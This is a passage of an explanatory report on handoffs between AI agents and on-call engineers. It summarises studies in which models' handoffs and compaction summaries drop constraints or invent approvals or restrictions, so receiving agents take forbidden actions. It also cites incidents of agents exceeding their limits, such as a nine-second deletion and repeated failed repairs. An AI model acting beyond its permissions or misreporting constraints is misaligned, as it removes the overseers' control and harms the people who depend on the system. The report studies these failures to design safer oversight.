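The hardest part is knowing which systems depend on which safeguards. An agent can list the backup under the database only if somebody has recorded that connection or the agent can discover it. Staff at the Buncefield depot could have listed every safeguard they knew was disabled and still left out the switch on Tank 912, because they didn't know it needed a padlock to work.

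## How language models weaken constraints when they write the handoff

A handoff can mention a constraint without making clear that it prohibits something. If the payments agent writes that finance "still has to reconcile the night's transactions", the engineer may read this as a chore for the morning rather than a ban on restarting the old site. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models soften constraints in this way when they write a handoff for another agent.

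### A missing approval that becomes a formality

Each test task is an office request that nobody may carry out yet. In one, a company wants to send out a vendor summary before a deadline. The summary describes non-public security controls, so it needs a security review, but the approval is missing.

A model acting as reviewer reads the full record and identifies this problem, which the researchers call a blocker. In a separate stage, a model writes the handoff. Another model, the executor, then picks an action from a fixed list. The executor receives the handoff, the goal and some notes about deadlines and other pressures, but not the policy or the approval records.

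In the vendor example, nothing about the approval had changed since the reviewer flagged it, but the handoff described it as "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

The researchers describe a blocker with four fields, which also fit finance's rule in the payments outage.

| Field | Vendor summary | Payments outage |
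|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send the summary | Do not let the old site take payments |
| Unmet prerequisite | Security approval | Finance has not reconciled the night's transactions |
| Responsible authority | The security reviewers | Finance's duty manager |
| Permitted fallback | Request approval | Leave the old site off |

A handoff can mention a constraint without keeping it binding. The vendor handoff mentioned the missing approval, so the executor could have answered correctly if asked whether the summary was approved. But the handoff no longer required approval before the summary was sent. A check for factual errors could easily miss this change, because the sentence about the missing approval is true.

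### Which handoffs lost the constraint

The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every run, so any loss happened later. The researchers counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff omitted it, postponed it, turned it into a caveat, or left out details that the executor needed. The table gives the main results.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Runs with a forbidden action |
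|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Cited a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept the fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. One likely reason is that compression mostly removes information, and an executor that finds a gap may still choose the safe option. A handoff that defers the approval can suggest that someone is already handling it. In one example, the handoff left an old memory note looking like authorisation and passed on a duty to check approval without naming who should do it.

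Summaries can also weaken constraints before anything goes wrong. In a separate comparison, light summarising deactivated a quarter of the blockers and caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-stage handoff deactivated all of them, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 54 per cent of runs. A company that counted only bad outcomes would have missed the blockers lost to light summarising.

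The scoring relied partly on the handoff writer's own account of what it had kept, so the results call for some caution. As a check, the researchers asked five other models to judge 240 handoffs without telling them how each one was produced. By majority vote, the judges found deactivated blockers in 90 per cent of the altered or partly repaired handoffs and 2 per cent of the preserved ones. The judges often disagreed with the original scoring about whether a handoff named the responsible authority, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

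### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues tested whether better text would change what the executor did by running each of 64 damaged handoffs through two executor set-ups. Without repairs, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2 per cent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2 per cent. After the researchers restored all four fields, it recognised the blocker in 99.2 per cent and never chose a forbidden action.

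The stop label mattered most. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding the label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding the prerequisite alone, which told the executor that approval was missing, reduced them only to 73.4 per cent.

Much of this comes from the executor's instructions, which were to trust the handoff, choose a safe fallback if it contained an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-blocking. The executor could therefore treat "approval is missing" as a caveat and proceed, whereas "blocked" called for the fallback. An engineer has no such instructions and might stop when she reads "approval is missing," even if the handoff doesn't label it a blocker.

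Restoring everything except the label also reduced forbidden actions, to 7.0 per cent. Those repairs still stated which action was forbidden and replaced the handoff's recommended action with the fallback, so the executor had other reasons to choose safely.

The researchers also tried leaving the handoffs unedited and changing what happened just before the action. A mild instruction to check for visible authorisation cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent. Stricter instructions, or a simulated lookup of the permission, cut it to zero. The blocker was still deactivated in 95.3 per cent of the handoffs.

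A permission check can block an agent's action without correcting its handoff note, which matters when someone else relies on that note. Suppose that at 03:00 a check stops the payments agent from restarting the old site. At 04:00 the agent sends the engineer its uncorrected note, which describes the old site as "available once finance catches up". She has the passwords and can restart the site by hand, bypassing the check. A company needs both the check, to stop the agent's next action, and a corrected note for whoever takes over.

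### How far the experiment applies to a crisis

The tasks were invented office requests with a short list of possible actions, and permissions never changed during a task. In an outage, finance might lift its ban at 03:10, and the incoming party would need to know that. The researchers suggest also testing whether models drop constraints that have been lifted, since a model that never dropped any would also be unhelpful.

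The researchers also created the pressures in the table deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often an agent would defer ownership or compress its notes in ordinary work. In the tests of repeated compression, the model simulated the successive stages within a single response, whereas a real incident would have separate handoffs with work in between.

Models differed greatly in how often they deactivated the blocker. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in roughly two-thirds of runs across all the conditions. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 did so in 2.9 per cent of runs without extended reasoning and 17.6 per cent with it. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem, and a company can't assume that its own model behaves like the average.

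Finally, the receiver was always a model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would do better or worse. An engineer who knows the finance team might find the word "formality" odd and phone them, but if she has just woken up, she might read only the recommended action.

### Rules that disappear from short summaries

An agent can also lose a constraint in a handoff to itself. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. This may happen several times during a six-hour outage, often without anyone reading the summaries.

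Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, some routine work and then a request that would break the rule. While the rule was still in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs on average, with individual models ranging from 0 to 59 per cent. Three model judges assessed 81 compacted runs by majority vote. They found no violations where the summary had kept the rule, and violations in 40 per cent of runs where it hadn't.

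Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on external email. They went from zero to 50 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. Finance's ban on the old site is an organisation-specific rule, and a model would not learn from its general training that restarting that particular site is wrong.

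The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Summaries by GLM-5.1 led to violations in 7 to 13 per cent of runs, whichever of three models acted on them. When GLM-5.1 acted on a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rule in 53 per cent of runs. Assigning the repair to a more reliable model therefore gives little protection if a less reliable one writes the summary.

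When Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Violations returned to zero when the software put the rule back word for word after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

Facts survive this kind of shortening much better than the rules about how to use them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied private information in *Facts Without Rules*, such as a colleague's medical appointment that only the scheduler should know about. When three models wrote summaries of at most 25 words, they dropped between 25 and 39 per cent of the rules entirely but none of the facts that the next agent needed. Without the rule, the next agent would know about the appointment but not that it was confidential.

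When a rule survived, its wording still made a large difference. Agents disclosed the private fact in 77 of 144 runs when advised to "use discretion", but in only 7 when told plainly that it was confidential. By analogy, "be careful with the old site" is a poor way to pass on finance's rule, even if every word reaches the engineer.

### Approvals that nobody gave

Summaries can add rules as well as lose them. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared agents' summaries with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, two small models invented or overstated a restriction in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of summaries, and wrongly reported an approval in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. These rates are probably underestimates, because the two AI models that confirmed the errors checked only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

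False approvals are rarer but more dangerous. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Across two sets of tests, agents that received a false approval took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, the count fell to 7, and agents that received the full history took no unauthorised actions. Combining the two sets was not part of the original plan, and a later set showed a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

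False restrictions had less consistent effects. Removing them made agents ask for fewer unnecessary approvals in early tests, but the main planned test on new tasks found no clear difference. In an outage, a false restriction could still waste minutes while the engineer looks for someone to approve a step that needs no approval.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have started with a vague instruction, "Some actions need approval." Chu changed it to say that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. This change works only if somebody has written down the real requirements.

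### Clinical notes drafted by models

Hospital studies offer evidence on human readers, although they evaluate notes about patients rather than constraints on an agent. In an early test at a New York emergency department, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2, released in 2023, to write the notes that accompany patients to a ward (*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, 2024). Three emergency physicians compared its notes for 50 patients with notes doctors had written.

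The reviewing physicians rated the model's notes 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the doctors' notes. None of the errors seemed life-threatening. But in 8.7 per cent of the ratings, the physicians thought missing information in the model's note could cause a serious safety problem, and in 7.3 per cent they thought faulty logic could. The doctors' notes received no such ratings. Invented facts were rare and mostly harmless.

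Automatic scores, by contrast, favoured the model on every measure. These scores reward overlap with a reference text or the source records, while doctors write tersely and add things they know that are not in the records. A company that grades its agent's briefings with similar software could be misled.

Newer systems have narrowed the gap, but their summaries are still less complete. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. Reviewers who didn't know which version a model had written found the two about equally correct. The model's summaries were shorter but less complete, and both reviewers trusted 85.3 per cent of them, compared with 95.5 per cent of the doctors'.

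Some results favour the model. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians revising summaries of 100 hospital stays changed an average of 31.5 per cent of the model's text and 44.8 per cent of the text written by other physicians. Both studies concern hospital discharge documents, which doctors have more time to check than an engineer has to check a handoff at 02:24.

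Omissions are more common than inventions across several systems. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences in which 3.45 per cent involved an omission and 1.47 per cent an invention. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians who used a summary tool built into their record system also reported missing or confusing information more often than inventions. One invention was still serious, because the tool described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". Changing one adjective in this way can alter treatment, much as the word "formality" altered the vendor task.

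Three hospitals in Taiwan already use model-drafted notes for routine nursing handovers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average time to prepare a patient's handover fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes. Nurses revised between 51 and 86 per cent of the drafts before confirming them, depending on the hospital, shift and month.

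The study did not measure accuracy, so those revisions may have corrected dangerous errors or only changed the style. It also had only one month of earlier data and no comparison group. One hospital's counts of revised drafts are identical in October and November on all three shifts, which suggests a mistake in the data. Still, the nurses' frequent changes are a reason to have someone read an agent's draft before it goes to the next shift, if there is time.

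Models can also check handovers that people conduct themselves. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, asked models to find which standard items nurses had covered. The best model scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.41 at finding uncertain wording, such as "bloods to be checked later", which doesn't say who will check them. The two nurses who prepared the correct answers barely agreed about which phrases were uncertain, so part of the low score may reflect an unclear task. For now, such a checker is more likely to notice missing allergy information than a blood test that nobody has been assigned to check.

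### Summary, structured fields or full log

An agent could pass on a prose summary, a set of structured fields or its full log. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda et al., 2026) compared these on 739 invented tasks that one model had started and another had to continue. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did with each. The prose summary, the structured fields and the recent part of the log all had the same length limit.

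| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Recent part of the log | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Structured fields | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full log | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The prose summary did slightly worse than passing on the end of the log. Some summaries ran out of space, but structured fields still had an advantage on tasks where this didn't happen. The full log did best, but even with it GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in four out of ten tasks. It did far better when the researchers gave it the correct current state, which suggests that much of the difficulty is working out that state from a record of events. Software can often avoid the problem by querying the live system.

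The advantage of structured fields is less certain than the table suggests. All six models in the study fully completed more tasks with structured fields than with the recent log. But when Li and colleagues also required the receiver to report an order's status correctly, five of the six did worse with structured fields, although most of those differences could be due to chance. Structured fields can hurt when the receiver needs information that the format has no field for.

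The receiver can act wrongly even when the record is clear. In 2 of 114 runs where the structured fields plainly showed that an address update was complete, the receiver made the update again. That mistake is harmless with an address change but would do harm if the receiver re-entered forty payments.

For coding work, the full log was also the most useful to another agent. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent and gave its unfinished work to three successor models. Compared with the code alone, adding the log cut the typical number of steps by 57 to 59 per cent. Adding prose or structured notes cut it by 20 to 46 per cent, and neither kind of note was consistently better. Every successor solved the most tasks with the log, although the gains were modest for two of the three.

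A person can't use a log so easily. At 250 words a minute, the roughly 80,000 characters added by the typical log in that study would take nearly an hour to read, while the notes added fewer than 3,000 and would take about two minutes. Longer notes for people involve the same trade-off. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) found that longer notes left out less, but warns that clinicians would have more to check.

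Linking each statement to its source is a promising compromise. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested summaries of heart-failure patients' records. Each summary listed a fixed set of items and linked key details to the original records. In a small pilot, physicians using the summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate.

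The best format therefore depends on who is taking over. When the engineer hands the repair back to an agent at 04:00, she can pass on the whole log and the current state. When the agent hands over to her, it should send short fields with links. In both cases, ordinary software rather than a model should copy each prohibition and its stop label into the handoff.

Copying a rule protects it only if the original entry is right. Wang and colleagues found that a list of who may see each fact stopped all leaks in two of their three models. When they reversed the entries, the same two models leaked in 44 and 38 of 48 runs. If finance approves the old site at 02:20 and withdraws approval at 02:22, the field has to show the withdrawal, and the engineer should be able to open finance's message and check.

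## When an agent should hand over, and how long a person needs to take control

An agent has to call an engineer some time before it needs her. Even with a good briefing, she needs time to reach a computer, read the briefing, find out what is happening and decide what to do before she can give safe orders. Researchers have measured this delay most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and then ask the driver to take over.

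### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time was measured from the request (or from the hazard, if there was no request) to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies reported 520 average times for drivers in different conditions, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

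The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the drivers faced very different situations. In one experiment, they braked for a red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest experiment, they had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats, so a slow takeover may be careful. A very fast one may mean the driver had to swerve.

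| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Alert by sound instead of by sight only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Driver could see the request coming | 0.54 seconds faster |

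Only the figures for handheld devices and second takeovers are based on more than five studies. Estimates of some other effects vary widely between reviews. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that an alert cuts takeover time by 64.7 per cent, while Zhang and colleagues found a reduction of only 0.58 seconds.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest people need. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take control in a simulator when there was no emergency. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been watching the system. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*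 (2017). The researchers want designers to allow for the whole range, because a driver who has to hurry may swerve or brake harshly when nothing on the road requires it.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations that drivers get between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. In the studies it compared, drivers took over after 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning left them another 6 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the warning was for what drivers do after taking over. Drivers may also ignore a request that comes too early because they take it for a false alarm.

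These times are too short to apply to an outage, because a driver is already sitting in the car, while an on-call engineer may be asleep in another room. But a few engineers will probably also take far longer than the average. If a company sets its agent's deadline by the average response time, a sizeable minority of pages will not be answered in time.

### Reacting, controlling and understanding

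The usual measures of takeover time capture only the start of a takeover. Liang and colleagues measure the time until the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers commonly define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. A driver can do either without controlling the car well or knowing why the car issued a takeover request.

Drivers seem to put their hands on the wheel largely by reflex, and the time this takes changes little from one situation to another. They take deliberate control later, after a delay that varies more, and understanding the situation can take longer still. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, drivers given seven seconds' warning still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. *When Context Dominates* (2026) attributes part of this problem to what drivers do beforehand, since reading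 or watching a film leaves them less aware of the road.

Awareness of the situation affects some stages of a takeover more than others. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that more aware drivers looked back at the road and pressed the control switch sooner. But awareness added little to predictions of when they would make a deliberate input, once the analysis included a second factor.

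In the payments outage, the engineer reacts when she acknowledges the page, and she can act once she logs in at 02:24. She understands the situation only when she can explain which site is taking payments, what the agent is still doing and what finance has forbidden. A company that records how fast its engineers acknowledge pages measures only their reaction time.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected when the airspeed readings no longer agreed. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

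| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot on the right says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | The copilot on the left says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous warning of a stall (a loss of lift) begins |
| 2:11:37 | The copilot on the left takes control, and the other takes it back almost at once without saying so |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns |
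| 2:14:28 | The recording ends |

The copilot took the controls almost immediately, which is an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving studies, and he announced it in the standard words. But he didn't know why the autopilot had disconnected, and his inputs were abrupt and far too large for that altitude. The BEA thinks he reacted this way because he was surprised and lacked practice in flying by hand so high up. In less than a minute, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. According to the investigators, the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings.

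The autopilot passed on control with almost no situational context. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the screens showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and of some protections. No message named the cause. The copilot on the left read the messages aloud when he might have been watching the flight path, and none of them led him to the right procedure. (The aviation study that Woods summarises found other "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control".)

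The crew didn't need a full diagnosis in those first seconds. The BEA found that brief losses of airspeed did not endanger a flight as long as the crew kept the aircraft's angle, thrust and speed steady, so the safest first response was to do almost nothing. An agent will also sometimes have to hand over without warning, for example because it has lost access to its own data. Before that happens, it should try to leave the system in a state that will stay safe for a few minutes without intervention, and its briefing should begin with what the engineer should leave alone.

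### How long an agent should wait for an answer

An agent that asks for help also needs a rule for what to do if nobody replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) examines this problem using the Electric Elves, software assistants that managed meetings for a research group in California. An assistant could either ask its user whether he would arrive on time or make the decision itself.

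At first, the assistants sometimes waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then told them to act alone after five minutes. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another, following a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation that includes the likely quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply and the cost of delay. In one of its simpler forms, the agent asks a person and acts at time T if no answer has come. Let H be the value of the person's decision, A the value of the agent's, and W(t) the cost of waiting until time t. The reply has probability density f(t), and S(T) is the probability that there is still no reply at T. The plan's expected value is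 then:

U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [A − W(T)]

The integral covers replies that arrive before T, and the second term covers the cases in which the agent has to act alone. To find the best T, differentiate with H and A held constant, remembering that S falls at the rate f:

U′(T) = f(T) [H − W(T)] − f(T) [A − W(T)] − S(T) W′(T)

U′(T) = f(T) (H − A) − S(T) W′(T)

The cost already paid, W(T), cancels out because it is the same whoever decides. Setting U′(T) to zero and dividing by S(T) gives the stopping condition:

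[f(T) / S(T)] × (H − A) = W′(T)

The fraction f(T)/S(T) is the hazard rate, the chance per minute that the person replies now, given that she hasn't replied yet. The right-hand side is the loss from waiting one more minute. When that loss rises over time, the agent should wait while the hazard rate times the gain from a human decision exceeds it, and act when the two are equal.

Suppose the engineer takes 10 minutes to reply on average and is equally likely to reply in the next minute however long the agent has already waited. Her reply times then follow an exponential distribution with a hazard rate of 0.1 per minute. Her decision is worth 20 points more than the agent's. Waiting t minutes loses 0.1t² points, so after t minutes the loss is growing by 0.2t points per minute. The condition becomes 0.1 × 20 = 0.2T, which gives T = 10 minutes. She will have replied by then in 63 per cent of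 cases.

| How long the agent waits | Average gain over acting at once |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.1 points |
| 10 minutes | 7.4 points |
| 20 minutes | 5.4 points |
| 40 minutes | 1.5 points |
| Indefinitely | 0 points |

In this case, waiting indefinitely for the engineer is no better than never asking, because the occasional very long delay cancels out the benefit of the engineer's better decisions.

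The best limit depends heavily on how quickly the person tends to answer and how much better their decision would be than the agent's. Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device. If the engineer in the example also took an hour on average, the agent should wait only 1 minute 40 seconds, since another minute would rarely bring an answer. If she still averaged 10 minutes but her decision were worth 200 points more than the agent's, it should wait 100 minutes. Scerri and colleagues found that their five-minute limit worked well when the user and the assistant made about equally good decisions, but very badly when the user's decisions were ten times better.

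If every minute of delay loses the same number of points, the rule has the agent either wait indefinitely or act at once. In the example, the expected benefit of waiting is always 2 points a minute. If each minute of delay loses 1 point, waiting is worthwhile now and will be just as worthwhile in an hour, so the agent should never take the decision back. If each minute loses 3 points, the agent should act at once. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion about leaving control with a person indefinitely when the chance of a reply is constant and the losses from delay don't accelerate.

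The longer an engineer goes without answering a page, the less likely she is to answer at all. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the page reached her and a 20 per cent chance that her phone is off. If it reached her, she replies after five minutes on average. The hazard rate (the chance per minute of a reply, given none so far) then falls as the silence continues. If a reply is worth 20 points and each minute of waiting loses 1 point, the agent should stop waiting after about 12 minutes.

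### Time to understand, and actions that buy time

This rule treats a reply as a decision. If the agent gives the engineer five minutes from the page at 02:19, it will act at 02:24, just as she logs in and starts reading. She might then begin a repair based on a briefing that is already out of date. An acknowledgement should therefore stop the countdown and start a longer one, to give her time to understand the problem. Her decision will also improve as she reads. In the original model, the quality of a decision can change over time, but the equations have no separate stage between answering and understanding.

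The rule also assumes that the agent is allowed to act when the time runs out. If a person must approve making the backup copy live, the agent can't treat the engineer's silence as approval and should page somebody else.

In many crises the agent has a third option, a holding action that keeps things from getting worse while it waits. The simple formula omits this, but the full model includes actions that gain time in exchange for a penalty, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. Suppose that in the first example the agent can take a holding action at minute 10 that returns the penalty for waiting to its starting rate. The calculation then begins again, and waiting is worth another 7.4 points on average. The agent should take the holding action if the penalty for taking it is less than 7.4 points.

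Scerri and colleagues show that giving a person more time to respond helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. Extra minutes don't help if an engineer is about to answer anyway or has their phone off. In the payments outage, the agent could gain time by keeping both sites closed to payments while it continues to copy transactions. The company would lose sales but avoid having two ledgers that disagree.

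### When repairs have changed the problem

The calculation also assumes that the problem will be the same whenever the engineer arrives. In August 2026, Hochstein described an incident he expects in which this isn't true. A team lets its agents make repairs, which works for many faults. Then the agents encounter a complex fault they can't fix, and their repeated attempts make it worse. People get involved only after that, when an agent finally pages them or somebody notices that something is badly wrong.

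The responders then have to understand the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs at the same time. Hochstein imagines them fighting agents that keep making changes. In the payments outage, an agent might restart the database, which erases evidence of the fault from the database's memory. It might then send half the traffic elsewhere and raise a limit on connections. When the engineer logs in, she can't tell which errors come from the failing disk and which from the repairs.

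The captain of Air France 447 returned to a similar situation, although people had caused the changes. The faulty readings had lasted about a minute at most. When he came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, because the measured speed was too low for the system to work. When the copilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the warning started again. The BEA thinks it was already too late to recover when the captain walked in.

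Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, based partly on security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict, which is debatable, since they may also get better at recognising when to stop. But his scenario requires only one bad decision, in which the agent tries again instead of calling someone. In terms of the waiting rule, each failed repair lowers the value of the decision a person can eventually make, so the agent should ask a person sooner than a calculation based on time alone would suggest.

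### Triggers for an earlier handoff

Scerri and colleagues describe earlier systems that transferred control when the agent was uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the agent lacked the ability to decide. In an outage, a company could also have the agent hand over after a set number of failed repairs or a set amount of time. The table's comparison of four triggers is based on reasoning because experiments that test them against each other in real outages are hard to find.

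| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss | Possible rule for the payments outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Repairs that pile up and change the problem | A first repair that does the damage | Hand over after one failed repair |
| Irreversibility | Steps that nobody can undo | Many small changes that are confusing together | Get an order before making the backup copy live |
| Low confidence | Faults that the agent recognises as unfamiliar | Confident mistakes | Page if two causes fit the evidence about equally well |
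| Elapsed time | Slow progress, whatever the reason | Damage done in seconds | Page if payments have been off for two minutes |

Low confidence is probably the least reliable trigger on its own, because it depends on the judgement of an agent that may be wrong. An agent that has mistaken a coincidence for a cause may be too confident to hand over. A time limit doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, and ordinary software can enforce it. But it would have been useless at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

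Irreversible steps should have the strictest handoff rule, since a person who takes over after a permanent mistake can't undo it. But someone has to list these steps in advance, including those that become irreversible only after a few minutes, such as moving a database.

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. A restart should count as a failure if the fault returns afterward. An agent could be allowed a second attempt if it has completely undone the first and checked the result.

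A company can use all four triggers and have the agent page an engineer when any of them is met. A page doesn't transfer command, so the agent can send it early and give the engineer time to understand the problem before she has to decide anything.

Liang and colleagues suggest setting a driver's warning time by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. An agent can subtract the same total from a deadline to work out when to page someone. By 02:13, the agent could predict from its copying speed that someone would have to decide at about 02:31 whether to make the backup copy live. If the engineer needs five minutes to log in and ten to understand the situation, a three-minute buffer means paging her at 02:13. The agent paged her at 02:19, so she won't be ready until 02:34, and the payment outage will last three minutes longer than necessary.

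Early pages also have drawbacks. They wake people for faults that the agent then fixes, and engineers who get too many pages may start to ignore them, especially if several agents are sending them at once.

### Loss of practice

If agents fix the routine faults, engineers will take over less often, and the faults they get will be harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the ordinary work in which operators practise but leaves them responsible for abnormal situations, so they need more training than before. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies this argument to software and predicts that the average outage will get shorter while the complex ones take much longer to fix.

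His claim is plausible, but he offers no measurements. He also works for Rootly, a company that helps build outage simulators, so he has an interest in the conclusion. Recent driving research mostly measures a different effect, a driver's loss of awareness during a few minutes of automated driving. A good briefing can help with lost awareness, but it can't replace a skill lost over a year.

Air France 447 offers some support for Bainbridge's argument. Neither copilot had received in-flight training in manual control at high altitude, because the autopilot normally handled this. An internal Air France review also found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. But the copilots may never have learned the particular skill they needed, rather than lost it. Engineers who join a team after agents have started handling its routine faults could be in the same position.

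A company can test whether its engineers are losing skill by giving them a simulated fault of the same difficulty every six months. This would be fairer than comparing repair times before and after it introduces agents, because the faults left for people will be harder.

### Drills

Rehearsal is the usual remedy for loss of practice. Kalache points out that modern jet engines fail in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never see a failure outside a simulator. American airline captains must still train or pass a check every six months. Rootly's simulator puts an engineer in command of an outage at an online shop, with language models playing colleagues who want answers. Kalache doubts that engineers could learn as much by asking an agent to explain its repairs, because they would be watching instead of doing the work themselves.

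There is some evidence that practice speeds up the first reaction. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took control a second faster the second time, but both attempts were usually in the same experiment. The figure doesn't measure how well they drove or how long the benefit lasted.

Both Air France copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, one about six months before the accident and the other about four. According to the BEA, this didn't help because the crew knew roughly what was coming in the exercise, and the speed readings differed without setting off a stream of other messages. In the accident, those messages hid the problem. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. The simulator could not reproduce the shock of an unexpected warning. Crews in several similar incidents had also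 dismissed the stall warning as false.

Drills are therefore more likely to help if engineers don't know the fault or the time in advance. They should also cover the handoff as well as the repair that follows. According to Kalache, Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work as well as simulation. A company could provide that work by giving engineers some of the real faults that agents would otherwise fix, choosing those where a slower repair would do little harm.

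A good exercise for the payments database might begin by paging an engineer without warning. She would find the copying half finished, an error in one line of the agent's briefing, and the agent still making changes that she has to stop before starting her own repair.

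## What happens when many agents ask for help at once

The rule for how long an agent should wait assumes one agent is asking one person. When a single fault makes hundreds of agents ask for help within minutes, even people with short takeover times can't keep up. This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The blackout, hour by hour

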